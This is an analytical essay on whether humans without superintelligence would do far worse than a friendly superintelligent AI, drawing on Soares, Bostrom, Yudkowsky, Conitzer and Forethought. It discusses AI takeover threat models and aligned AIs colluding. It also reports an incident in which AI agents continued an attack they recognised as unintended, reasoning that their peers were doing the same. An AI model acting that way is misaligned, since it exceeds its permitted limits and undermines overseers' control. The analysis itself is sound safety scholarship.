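# Would humans without superintelligence do far worse than a friendly superintelligent AI?

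## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Most of the argument over whether humanity should build one is about the danger, but a smaller body of writing is about what humanity would lose by never building one. In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, made an unusually strong claim about that loss. They wrote that unassisted, unmodified humans would produce drastically worse outcomes than a friendly superintelligent AI could.

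The humans in that sentence have roughly present-day minds. Their civilisation never builds superintelligence or radically amplifies its own intelligence, though it may have spacecraft, good medicine and as many centuries as it needs. They could gain or waste the reachable universe, which is the part our descendants could settle before meeting the cosmic horizon or another civilisation's borders. This makes the claim far larger than the usual case for AI. Microsoft AI, for instance, argues that the gains of the next few decades look much harder to achieve without AI. Soares guesses that giving up superintelligence for good would make the whole future worse by orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of a hundred or more.

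### What Soares and Bensinger argued

Bensinger expanded the essay from a shorter draft by Soares, and the opinions in it are Soares's. In effect, Soares ranks four possibilities for who controls the future, from best to worst: a friendly superintelligence, humans without superintelligence, a randomly chosen alien species, and misaligned AI. The alien species has survived its own invention of AI and now arranges our part of the universe to suit its goals. The misaligned AI is a superintelligence that humans built but failed to aim at what they would ideally want.

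Soares suspects a big drop in value at every step, but with varying confidence. He calls it likely that humanity's present approach to AI would turn out drastically worse than a random alien species. He calls it only plausible, and much harder to predict, that the aliens would in turn do drastically worse than unassisted humans. He puts no such qualifier on the drop from friendly superintelligence to unassisted humans.

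Soares brings in aliens to answer science fiction fans who may suspect that people who fear an AI-run universe are merely attached to human ways. He says he would be delighted by a future full of strange minds, and he expects the best possible future to look alien to us. He objects to misaligned AI because he thinks it would probably produce nothing worth being delighted by. He expects aliens to share some of our values, because evolution would have shaped theirs through a process something like the one that shaped ours. He sees much less reason to expect this of an AI whose developers trained it to become capable as fast as possible.

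The one practical lesson Soares drew from comparing humans with friendly superintelligence was that humanity should not permanently give up on building superintelligence. He still thought that building it with anything like the methods and understanding of 2022 would, by default, kill everyone and leave the reachable universe a wasteland, and he praised the people who wanted to delay until someone had solved the alignment problem. As far as he could see, hardly anybody was proposing to give up the technology forever. He found that outcome so implausible that, to set up the comparison, he had to imagine that we live in a simulation whose operator keeps stopping us from building it.

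Provided that no aliens or alien-built AI overran humanity, Soares expected unassisted humans to do rather well, and he put most of his probability on the top two steps of the seven-step scale of outcomes he and Bensinger used. He still called that future a huge tragedy compared with what it could have been. So a "drastically worse" future could still contain galaxies full of people leading happy lives.

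### Superintelligence and friendliness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the usual definition of superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community doesn't qualify either, although it achieves things no single person could. Its members are too loosely connected to form one intellect, and it does many things worse than an individual does. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with it. By this definition, a human civilisation does not become a superintelligence just by growing larger and more knowledgeable.

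Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Soares and Bensinger work, coined the technical term "friendly AI". In *Friendly AI*, he explains it as an advanced AI successfully aligned with some idealised version of humane values. Such a system need not be compassionate, fun to be with or even sentient, according to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started. According to a later note on that entry, researchers dropped the phrase in favour of "AI alignment" from around 2015.

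The older word is still useful because it distinguishes friendliness from obedience. A superintelligence that carried out its company directors' every wish and ignored everyone else would be obedient but unfriendly, and Bostrom listed this among the main ways building superintelligence could go wrong. Obedience also depends on sensible orders, and Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it difficult to instruct a superintelligence sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions. A goal that sounds kind can also have terrible results when a powerful system pursues the wrong version of it. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI trained to make humans smile that then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

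### What people would want, and whose good counts

If friendliness means serving what people would ideally want, "ideally" needs a definition. The best-known attempt at one is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said but hasn't helped him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

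CEV applies the same correction to all of humanity and to much harder questions. It is what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more the people it wished to be. Yudkowsky added that people should have "grown up farther together", because nobody forms values in isolation. The clause about the people we wish to be matters a great deal, as another of his cases shows. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that an extrapolated Fred would not want to kill Steve.

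The word "coherent" refers to how the proposal handles disagreement. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everyone, on reflection, would not want this to happen, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them. In the 2004 version, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the proposal isn't quite majority rule.

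Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure whose first task would be to find out what humanity wants to replace it with. He declared parts of the 2004 essay obsolete within two days of writing it. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, he added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate. The 2022 comparison doesn't address this difficulty because it starts from the assumption that someone has succeeded in aiming the AI.

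Yudkowsky uses "cosmopolitan value" for the view that the good of every kind of mind counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have long used "cosmopolitan" more narrowly, for views that question special attachment to one's own country and fellow citizens. In LessWrong's *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky imagines an alien civilisation that at first seems bizarre and empty of anything we care about. If we understood it properly, we might see a galaxy worth no less than our own. Understanding a galaxy of paperclips, by contrast, would only confirm that it was horrible. So a cosmopolitan can welcome nearly any sort of mind and still care a great deal about what happens.

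Soares uses this standard whenever he calls one future better than another. He acknowledges that it is a human standard, found in our brains, though it isn't only about us. Bostrom, however, suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that the cosmos probably contains other powers with their own norms, and that we may have reason to build a superintelligence that conforms to those norms even where they differ from ours.

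### From Yudkowsky's early essays to 2022

Hopes for superintelligence came before most of the fears about it. *Positive visions for AI* traces the AI safety movement to an internet mailing list called SL4, where Yudkowsky and others discussed and aimed for an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI) and the settling of the universe. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to work out what design would make a superintelligence benevolent.

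In a 2003 paper, Bostrom made much of the case that Soares would later make. He argued that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could do it better than we can. If we were unsure how to value some outcome, we could ask it to estimate what we would have concluded after thinking for a very long time with more memory and better brains. He recommended building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, partly because it could protect us from other dangers such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

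A year later Yudkowsky focused on moral progress. People alive in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he asked whether people in the near future might see us as barbarians too. He argued that any list of principles that present-day programmers wrote into a superintelligence would preserve their blind spots, so he wanted a procedure that would find those first. He also said that the hard part was designing a framework for a lasting goal that wouldn't automatically wipe out the human species, rather than choosing something nice for the machine to do. He thought getting a self-modifying machine to keep a well-specified goal was relatively straightforward, at least in theory.

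Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide public. It likens humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. One chapter treats CEV as a case of indirect normativity, which Pablo's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The principle of epistemic deference comes from the same book. According to an EA Forum entry, it holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

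Yet the book also contains passages that support the other side. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence (2016)*, a blogger's selection, includes Bostrom's speculation that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. It also includes his view that a politically unified and wise humanity, with no more intellectual capability than people have now, could go slowly and still eventually reach its full potential. By then he had also become warier of moving fast, and compared humans facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb.

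### Three grounds and the support for each

Soares and earlier writers give three reasons to think humans without superintelligence would do far worse than a friendly superintelligent AI. A reader can accept any of them and reject the rest.

One reason is that humans would lose to a more capable rival. Soares expects that a civilisation without the greatest intelligence physics allows, and the technology that comes with it, would eventually meet aliens or an alien-built AI that had both. Human values would then matter only as far as the victor cared about them. His only evidence is that intelligent life on Earth seems to have appeared fairly early in cosmic history. He takes this as weak-to-moderate evidence that expansionist aliens are common, since they would leave no room for latecomers. He has to assume the rest, most importantly that no amount of numbers or preparation could make up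 for weaker minds. This argument doesn't depend on how wisely humans would behave, because they could govern themselves very well and still lose.

The claim that humans reason and coordinate poorly has much more evidence behind it. Soares points out that a person can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, and Bostrom points to the slow, unsteady progress of philosophy. Bostrom's example of poor coordination is the Baruch plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its brief nuclear monopoly and put the technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the Soviet Union could easily be outvoted, and an arms race followed. This evidence covers only people so far, and we need a further assumption to conclude that the same limits would still apply after a million years of better schools and institutions. Bostrom's argument about moral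 thinking is also conditional, since better reasoning helps only where moral questions have answers that reasoning can reach.

Another argument is that the best futures need better minds than ours, whoever is in charge. Soares believes that keeping minds near the human level rules out most of what there is to explore and a huge fraction of the potential value. Bostrom writes that Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem about as unlike as two people can be, but are practically clones in the space of all possible minds. So other minds could be very different from ours, but the claim that most of the value lies with them rests on an assumption about what is worth having, which no experiment anyone could run today would settle.

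Part of the claim follows from the definition of a friendly superintelligence, which is one that succeeds in serving what people would ideally want. If they would ideally want to be left alone, Yudkowsky's version would replace itself with something else or shut down in an orderly way. Soares likewise finds it entirely plausible that an aligned AI would set up some guardrails and then pass many of the choices back to humans. Because such a machine could leave humans to act on their own, it could hardly do worse than unassisted humans, judged by what people would ideally want. But the definition doesn't establish that it would do drastically better. That depends on how far humans could get alone and how much more the best futures are worth than very good ones.

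## Specifying the two futures

Soares expects how far humans could get alone to depend heavily on how much AI assistance or intelligence amplification the thought experiment allows them. The future with AI is also ambiguous, because people use "aligned" both for a machine that serves what humanity would ideally want and for one that merely carries out its owner's wishes. The 2022 claim is almost empty under some of these choices and may well be false under others.

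### What unassisted humans can use

Soares's unassisted humans never develop advanced AI, but he doesn't say what counts as advanced. When Bensinger answered readers' questions about the essay, he imagined these humans fighting a space battle with drones that they piloted by hand or with "crappy AI". So he apparently let them keep narrow AI, which can do only a limited range of tasks. Even a civilisation that kept only the AI systems of 2026 would have a lot of help with its research.

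Bensinger also took the thought experiment to allow mind uploading, which means running a person's mind as software. Without it, he found Soares's optimism about unassisted humans hard to credit. The second-best step on their scale may explain why, since it describes a reachable universe full of computers that run human civilisations, and biological people couldn't live in those. Uploads could think very fast, but they couldn't reason much better than people do now. A brain the size of Jupiter with built-in hardware for advanced mathematics is therefore out. A million copies of a great physicist, each thinking a thousand times faster than the original, are apparently in, although many people would call such a group superintelligent. (Under Bostrom's 2003 definition it probably wouldn't qualify, for the same reason that the scientific community doesn't.)

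Slow gains in intelligence are harder to classify. One reader pointed out that a million years holds at least ten thousand generations, and suggested that humanity could gain a few points of intelligence in each. The reader mentioned only building on the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, but selecting embryos would be another method. No single generation would do anything radical, but after a few hundred, people might be very unlike us, and we would be comparing two kinds of superhuman mind. Bensinger ruled this out, because on his reading nobody may drastically improve the quality of individual reasoning. In his chapter on ants, Conitzer sets a stricter rule that he calls the "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption, under which people stay physically much as they are today but their knowledge, culture and tools can keep developing.

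The same reader argued that putting off superintelligence for five hundred years would lose humanity only a tiny share of the resources it could reach. Bensinger agreed, but replied that the essay was about never building it. Bensinger's own institute asks only for a delay. Its statement *The Problem* argues against building superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that humanity would survive it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes a newer call from the institute to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. If such a delay ended with a friendly superintelligence, the two futures would differ only in what was lost by waiting.

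### Why Soares needs a simulator

If Soares learned that humanity had gone without superintelligence forever, he would assume that it had collapsed into a permanent bioconservative dictatorship, one that forbids people to alter human nature. This is presumably because people can copy AI software, so a ban would have to hold against every government, company and hobbyist for millions of years.

We would learn little about what human minds can do by comparing a friendly superintelligence with that dictatorship. The imaginary simulator avoids this problem by blocking the technology from outside, so nobody has to police anyone and people remain free to organise themselves as they like. Soares's forecast depends heavily on this freedom. If groups of pilgrims can always leave a failing society and try something new, he expects people with present-day intelligence to settle many of the stars and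 use them well. If they can't, he sees a big chance that humanity falls into some terrible state and stays there.

So the simulator makes the human future much better than it would be under any real ban Soares can imagine. Using his comparison to judge a real ban would require also counting the harm done by enforcing it, which might be enormous.

Soares doesn't argue that every milder way of enforcing a ban would fail. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone asked for good futures that could last a billion years or more without a friendly superintelligence, and for an explanation of what would stop people from building an unfriendly one in each. One reply proposed a stable world government, founded by a few people whose intelligence was exceptional or artificially raised. They would upload human minds and gradually make them smarter, because they judged this safer than building friendly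 AI. That government needn't be a dictatorship, but its founders and citizens would soon have far better minds than Soares allows.

Another possible enforcer is a limited AI. Soares distinguishes between an "easy" and a "hard" alignment problem. The easy problem is to aim a powerful AI at the single task of keeping dangerous AI from spreading, and the hard problem is to aim it at anything we like, however open-ended. His friendly superintelligence requires a solution to the hard problem. A civilisation that had solved only the easy one could use its AI for that single task while people did the rest of their thinking themselves. Soares wants this arrangement to be temporary, to give humanity as much time as it needs. If it became permanent, it would be the closest real equivalent of his simulator, though the humans would have help from an AI.

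### Is friendly superintelligence good by definition?

The essay describes the AI side as a future in which humanity solves all the problems of aiming superintelligence at what we would ideally want. One reader objected that this makes the answer automatic, because it is like asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes.

Bensinger mostly accepted this. He expected nearly everyone to agree that a superintelligence aimed this way would produce outcomes about as good as possible, and he thought most remaining disagreement would come from different uses of words like "ideally" and "good". He would happily have skipped the question but kept it as a baseline for the others. He thought the question about misaligned AI had more substance. People who agree to call a misaligned AI bad can still disagree about whether it would do something close to what we wanted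 or something wildly different.

His use of "aligned" also depends heavily on results. He imagined an alien who wants only to fill the universe with computing hardware, and who builds an AI that does so because it values calculating pi. Bensinger would say that this AI is aligned with the alien by accident. Großmann warns against judging alignment by outcomes in this way, because almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment can then be used to explain every failure. He gives the example of an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of its time, it has done what its makers wanted. If Transformers cause a disaster decades later, someone judging by results could decide that the AI was misaligned all along. Similarly, if a supposedly friendly superintelligence produced a mediocre future, its defenders could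 always say that it had never been friendly.

Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, much as a court in a negligence case considers what people could have known when they acted. If we define the AI side as a superintelligence that faithfully carries out CEV, the claim could then be false. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on little beyond preventing disasters, the machine would do little else, and humanity might end up close to where it would have been without it. We would also have to say whose wishes count and when, because, as Großmann points out, living with AI may change the values by which people judge it.

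The definition can also hide the choice of goal. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* separates "aimability" (getting an AI to do what its maker or owner intends) from "goalcraft" (choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes). Soares's friendly superintelligence needs both, but researchers have used "alignment" to mean either one. In a discussion of *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, one researcher recalls that the institute first defined an aligned AI as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The same researcher used the word to mean getting an AI to try to do what you want, and progress on that problem could still leave us with a superintelligence that reliably does something foolish.

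Part of Soares's claim is true by definition, but he still has to show two things that aren't obvious: that humans alone would fall far short of the best futures, and that a superintelligence with a goal chosen beforehand would get much closer to them.

### Aligned AI in competition

Another reader found even the supposedly easy question about friendly superintelligence hard to answer. This reader could imagine many groups getting strong, aligned AI at around the same time and using it unwisely, with each following its own short-term incentives until together they caused a disaster. That possibility roughly halved the odds this reader gave to a good outcome.

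Großmann makes a similar argument at length. He argues that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and that even a well-aligned collective can do damage once it interacts with changing incentives and human institutions. He cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents became better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned. This is evidence about present systems, and superintelligent ones might be much better at striking bargains. But a system that bargains very well for its owner may still help the owner win a race that everyone would be better off avoiding.

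A single superintelligence would avoid these races. But as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out, it would have no backup and no rival to check it if its alignment were subtly wrong or if conditions changed beyond anything in its training. Many separate systems would provide some of that protection, though they could also collude or deadlock.

Soares could answer that a world wrecked by competing AIs doesn't count as the friendly future, because people there haven't solved all the problems of aiming superintelligence at what we would ideally want. That is fair under his definition, but it makes the friendly future much harder to reach. People would have to agree on how to use the technical solution as well as find it, and according to the claim, poor coordination is one of the main failings of unassisted humans.

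How much the reader's factor of two matters depends on the gap between the two futures. Suppose a friendly superintelligence would produce a future worth 100 and unwise deployment would produce one worth nothing. At even odds, the expected value (the probability-weighted average) of deploying AI is 50. That is fifty times better than unassisted humans if they would achieve 1, as someone who shares Soares's guess about orders of magnitude might think, but worse if they would achieve 60. If competing superintelligences could produce something worse than an empty universe, the expected value of deployment is below 50, so a factor of two understates the loss.

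### Could humans give sensible instructions?

So far we have assumed that somebody could tell a superintelligence what to aim for. Conitzer doubts this because he expects a superintelligence to have options that humans could never have imagined and that fit our concepts badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as ants understand them. He writes seven short memoirs by these humans.

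In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They have never developed science, so when a disease kills the colonies, they don't know what to do. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they can't grasp what a farm is.

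The next three memoirs describe arrangements that are safer but help less. In one, humans can study anything but act only on the old tasks, so they identify the deadly fungus and then return to building bridges. In another, they can only pass on information, and nobody can explain infection to an ant. In the third, they can act on what they know, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

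In the last two memoirs, humans have much more freedom. In one, they can do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories and guard the ants against new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes. The ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

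The Council is doing for ants roughly what CEV would do for people. Conitzer isn't sure that the Council's question means anything, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own theory of what is good for ants. Conitzer thinks a great deal depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them, but we might not like what it found. He asks whether we would accept letting humanity gradually die out in favour of a society of lizards if that turned out to be the right thing to do.

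This is a serious problem for Soares's claim because "drastically better" refers to the strange and wonderful futures that unassisted humans would never reach, and we could give the least guidance about those. A superintelligence that only prevented plagues and asteroid strikes would still help us greatly, and even the sixth memoir, which Conitzer finds troubling, leaves the ants safer than they would be alone.

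One reply is that people have language and can grasp general principles, so with enough help we could perhaps understand anything important that a superintelligence understood. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already near its limit, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. As evidence against it, he points out that we still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Another reply is that Soares's friendly superintelligence could help willing people become wiser in small steps, asking at each one whether they want to continue. Conitzer deliberately excludes that possibility, so his argument is strongest against a superintelligence that serves people whose minds stay unchanged. He doesn't think aligning a superintelligence is hopeless, and suggests that a long period of reflection might produce a reasonably good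 solution.

### A superintelligence that serves one ruler

A superintelligence that follows its instructions perfectly could still be a disaster. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this risk as one half of a dilemma. A misaligned AI might take over the world, but a fully aligned one pursues human goals, and will pursue terrible ones if the people in charge of it are thoughtless or malicious. The reader who wrote about slow gains in intelligence also thought it quite likely that a more or less random person or group, such as a government leader or a corporate board, would be in the right place to seize power. The reader's guesses at the result ranged from losing 20 or 30% of the future's value to something far worse than nothing.

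Bensinger replied that such people wouldn't need to be selfless. He reckoned that the resources in a hundredth of a single galaxy would more than satisfy the selfish desires of everyone alive, so a greedy ruler would have no selfish reason to make the rest of the universe worse for anyone. This is a good answer about greed, but it doesn't address a ruler who is cruel or who sincerely believes in a dreadful ideology. Bensinger also accepted that even unselfish people might use the remaining resources badly.

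Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares the danger of human takeover with the more familiar danger of AI takeover. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes the piece as a rough research note. The note first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI for appearing kind and helpful, and can watch it far more closely than society watches a person. The AI systems of early 2025 seemed nicer, more patient and more honest than most people.

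But an AI or human who seized power wouldn't be average. If an AI has taken over, its training has failed in some way, and its values might be much worse than expected. Forethought thinks this is only a moderate reason to expect terrible values, because developers might succeed in giving an AI decent aims but fail to make it accept human control. A human who takes over is also likely to be worse than average, with a good chance of being narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Humans are also more prone than AI to sadism and revenge. An AI capable of taking over would probably make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human would, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too. Overall, Forethought leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

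Forethought's main caveat is that it expected developers to train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success, with a smaller share of training in kindness and honesty. Such systems might waste large parts of the future. An incident from 2026 that Großmann describes fits this worry better than the picture of reliably nice AI. During the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had intended, but carried on. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

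Readers of the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, raised other doubts. One thought the arguments favoured human takeover, though with significant uncertainty. Another thought the note was right only if alignment turns out to be easy. A third argued that AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, and that things might still improve as long as people survive under a dictator. Someone replied that we can't infer much from past conquerors, because they needed other people's cooperation and a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't.

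That last point is relevant to unassisted humans, whom Forethought doesn't discuss. They have had plenty of tyrants, but all of them depended on soldiers and officials, and eventually died. An obedient superintelligence could replace the soldiers and officials, and perhaps keep the ruler alive. Even if Forethought's ranking is wrong, a superintelligence that serves one ruler could still be worse than no superintelligence.

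The table applies Soares's claim to three versions of the human side and two of the AI side.

| Human side | Superintelligence that serves what people would ideally want | Superintelligence that obeys one ruler or several competing owners |
|---|---|---|
| A dictatorship bans superintelligence forever | Nearly trivial: the definitions make one side a success and the other a failure | Doubtful: it may only replace one tyranny with another |
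| People with present-day minds keep narrow AI and uploading, and are free to spread | Plausible: it depends on how far they get and how much better the best futures are | Doubtful: it depends on what the owners want and whether they fight |
| People become smarter over thousands of generations | Doubtful: they might eventually match the superintelligence | Doubtful: they might become both wiser and more capable than the owners |

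## Choosing a scale on which one future is far worse

Soares expects unassisted humans to do rather well, but he still calls their future a huge tragedy. These views are consistent only if the best futures are much better than a universe of happy human lives, so we need some way to say how much better they are.

On Soares and Bensinger's scale, a future one step below the top could be slightly worse or far worse. The top step, Strong Utopia, covers futures that realise at least 95% of their potential value. The next, Weak Utopia, covers lesser futures that are still at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations. Those civilisations might be worth 90% of that potential or a thousandth of it. So Soares can put a future on the second-best of seven steps and still believe that it loses nearly all its potential value.

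### Measuring value by gambles

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill value futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and nothing of moral value takes its place. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it needn't be perfect. They place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles between these two. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

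On this scale, the best feasible future is ten times as good as a middling one if a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction is exactly as good as a guaranteed middling future.

To apply this to unassisted humans, suppose that a friendly superintelligence would deliver the best feasible future, and compare the certainty of galaxies full of happy people with a gamble between the friendly future and extinction. Someone who thinks the gamble becomes better once the chance of the friendly future passes 80% values the human future at 0.8, which makes the friendly future only 1.25 times as good. Someone whose threshold is 10% thinks the friendly future is ten times as good. Soares's guess of a factor of a hundred or more implies a threshold of 1% or lower. On this measure, he has to say that a 2% chance of the friendly future, with a 98% chance of extinction, is better than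 the certainty of galaxies full of happy people.

He doesn't have to say that anyone should take that gamble. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that a person can care about how good outcomes are without believing that we must always maximise the good by any means. We may, for example, have special obligations to people alive now.

The method works only for moral views that meet four conditions, known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Any two prospects must be comparable, and the rankings must not run in circles. No outcome can be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, would outweigh everything else. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two prospects must not change which is better. These conditions guarantee that suitable numbers exist, but they don't fix the zero point, which ratios depend on. If extinction is worth 0, the best future 1, a middling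 one 0.1 and the worst feasible one −1, then the best is ten times as good as the middling one. If the zero point is moved to the worst future, their values become 2 and 1.1, and the best is less than twice as good.

The numbers also mix value with attitudes to risk. Two people might agree about how much happiness, knowledge and beauty each future contains, but choose different odds because one is more averse to risking extinction. The method counts this as a disagreement about how good the middling future is. On this scale, a sufficiently cautious person will never rate a wonderful future "far worse" than any other.

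### A wonderful future that may fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "common-sense utopia" for a future that most people would gladly accept. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, and Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise. Animals and digital beings suffer very little. MacAskill thinks the step from today's world to this one could be very small compared with the step from this one to the best future we could feasibly achieve.

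The most obvious possible loss is scale. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A common-sense utopia, which never leaves the solar system, would achieve even less. Its inhabitants might never notice the loss, because filling distant galaxies with happy people would not benefit those already alive.

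But this loss has little bearing on the 2022 claim, because Soares's unassisted humans can also settle the stars, at least until a stronger rival stops them. If they settle the stars and a friendly superintelligence would still do a hundred times better, most of the difference has to come from how well each uses its resources.

Humans could use a galaxy badly in many ways without anyone complaining, for example by creating the wrong number or kind of lives. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the best use of a galaxy might be a vast number of modest lives. A smaller population of superb lives would then miss nearly all the value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and it subtracts value if it falls short. A galaxy of happy but very brief digital lives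 might then be worse than an empty one.

Digital minds raise further problems, which a civilisation of uploads would face immediately. If people own such minds and treat them as software, the minds may live much worse than they could have. If switching one off counts as a death, there may be an enormous number of deaths. If digital minds instead get full rights, their populations could grow so fast that they soon hold most of the votes. That might destroy nearly everything worthwhile on views that give distinctively human values special importance.

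People with different theories of wellbeing could also disagree about how good a future is. Hedonists think only conscious experience makes a life go well, preference theorists think it is getting what you want, and objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today the disagreement seldom matters, since money, health and education help on all three accounts. But a civilisation able to design new beings could fill space with "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist might call that future close to ideal, while an objective-list theorist might find almost nothing of value in it.

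Someone also has to decide who gets the stars. First come, first served could leave nearly everything to a few quick, ruthless people. Equal shares might give a lot to people who would waste it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would want most of the accessible universe left as a nature reserve, which others would see as wasting almost everything.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that a broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural or disruptive. The 2022 thought experiment amounts to such a ban for unassisted humans, since it rules out drastic improvements in the quality of minds. How much value would be lost depends on whether Soares is right that a huge fraction of the potential value lies with minds very different from ours.

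Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answer to any of these questions. They argue that often no choice would give a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. History is some evidence that people can live with a serious moral error for centuries without noticing.

### When factors multiply

A single flaw could remove most of a future's value if that value is a product of several factors rather than a sum. For example, we could score a future from 0 to 1 on each of five factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, fair treatment of digital minds and good use of space. A future that scores 0.7 on all five averages 0.7, but the product is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A future with four perfect scores and one of 0.1 averages 0.82, but the product is only 0.1. With equal scores, a civilisation would need about 0.87 on every factor to reach half the maximum value.

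Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the case where each score is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score stays at 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected product halves with each added factor. With five factors, it is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures then score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

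The same arithmetic can produce Soares's orders of magnitude from quite small differences. Suppose a friendly superintelligence would score 0.95 on every factor and unassisted humans 0.7. With five factors, the friendly future is between four and five times as good. With fifteen, it is about a hundred times as good. But nobody knows how many factors there are, and splitting one into two changes the answer.

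Assuming the five scores are independent also makes good futures look rarer than they may be. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do better than average at sharing out the stars. If the scores were always equal, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times its value under independence.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the idea that value multiplies with the example of a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. Such a life may be closer to the median than to the best. But someone who lacks only an ear for music still has most of what makes life good. The model treats every factor as essential, though some may only improve a life that is already good.

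### Which moral views are fussy

A moral view is fussy if only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, and easygoing if a wide range does. As a rough test, Moorhouse and MacAskill count a view as fussy if fewer than about 1% of futures would be worth at least 0.5, assuming that we survive and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

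The simplest case is a view on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources. To get close to the best possible future, a civilisation then has to control almost everything it could reach and use almost all of it in close to the single best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than ordinary good ones, because many things we value already vary this way. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

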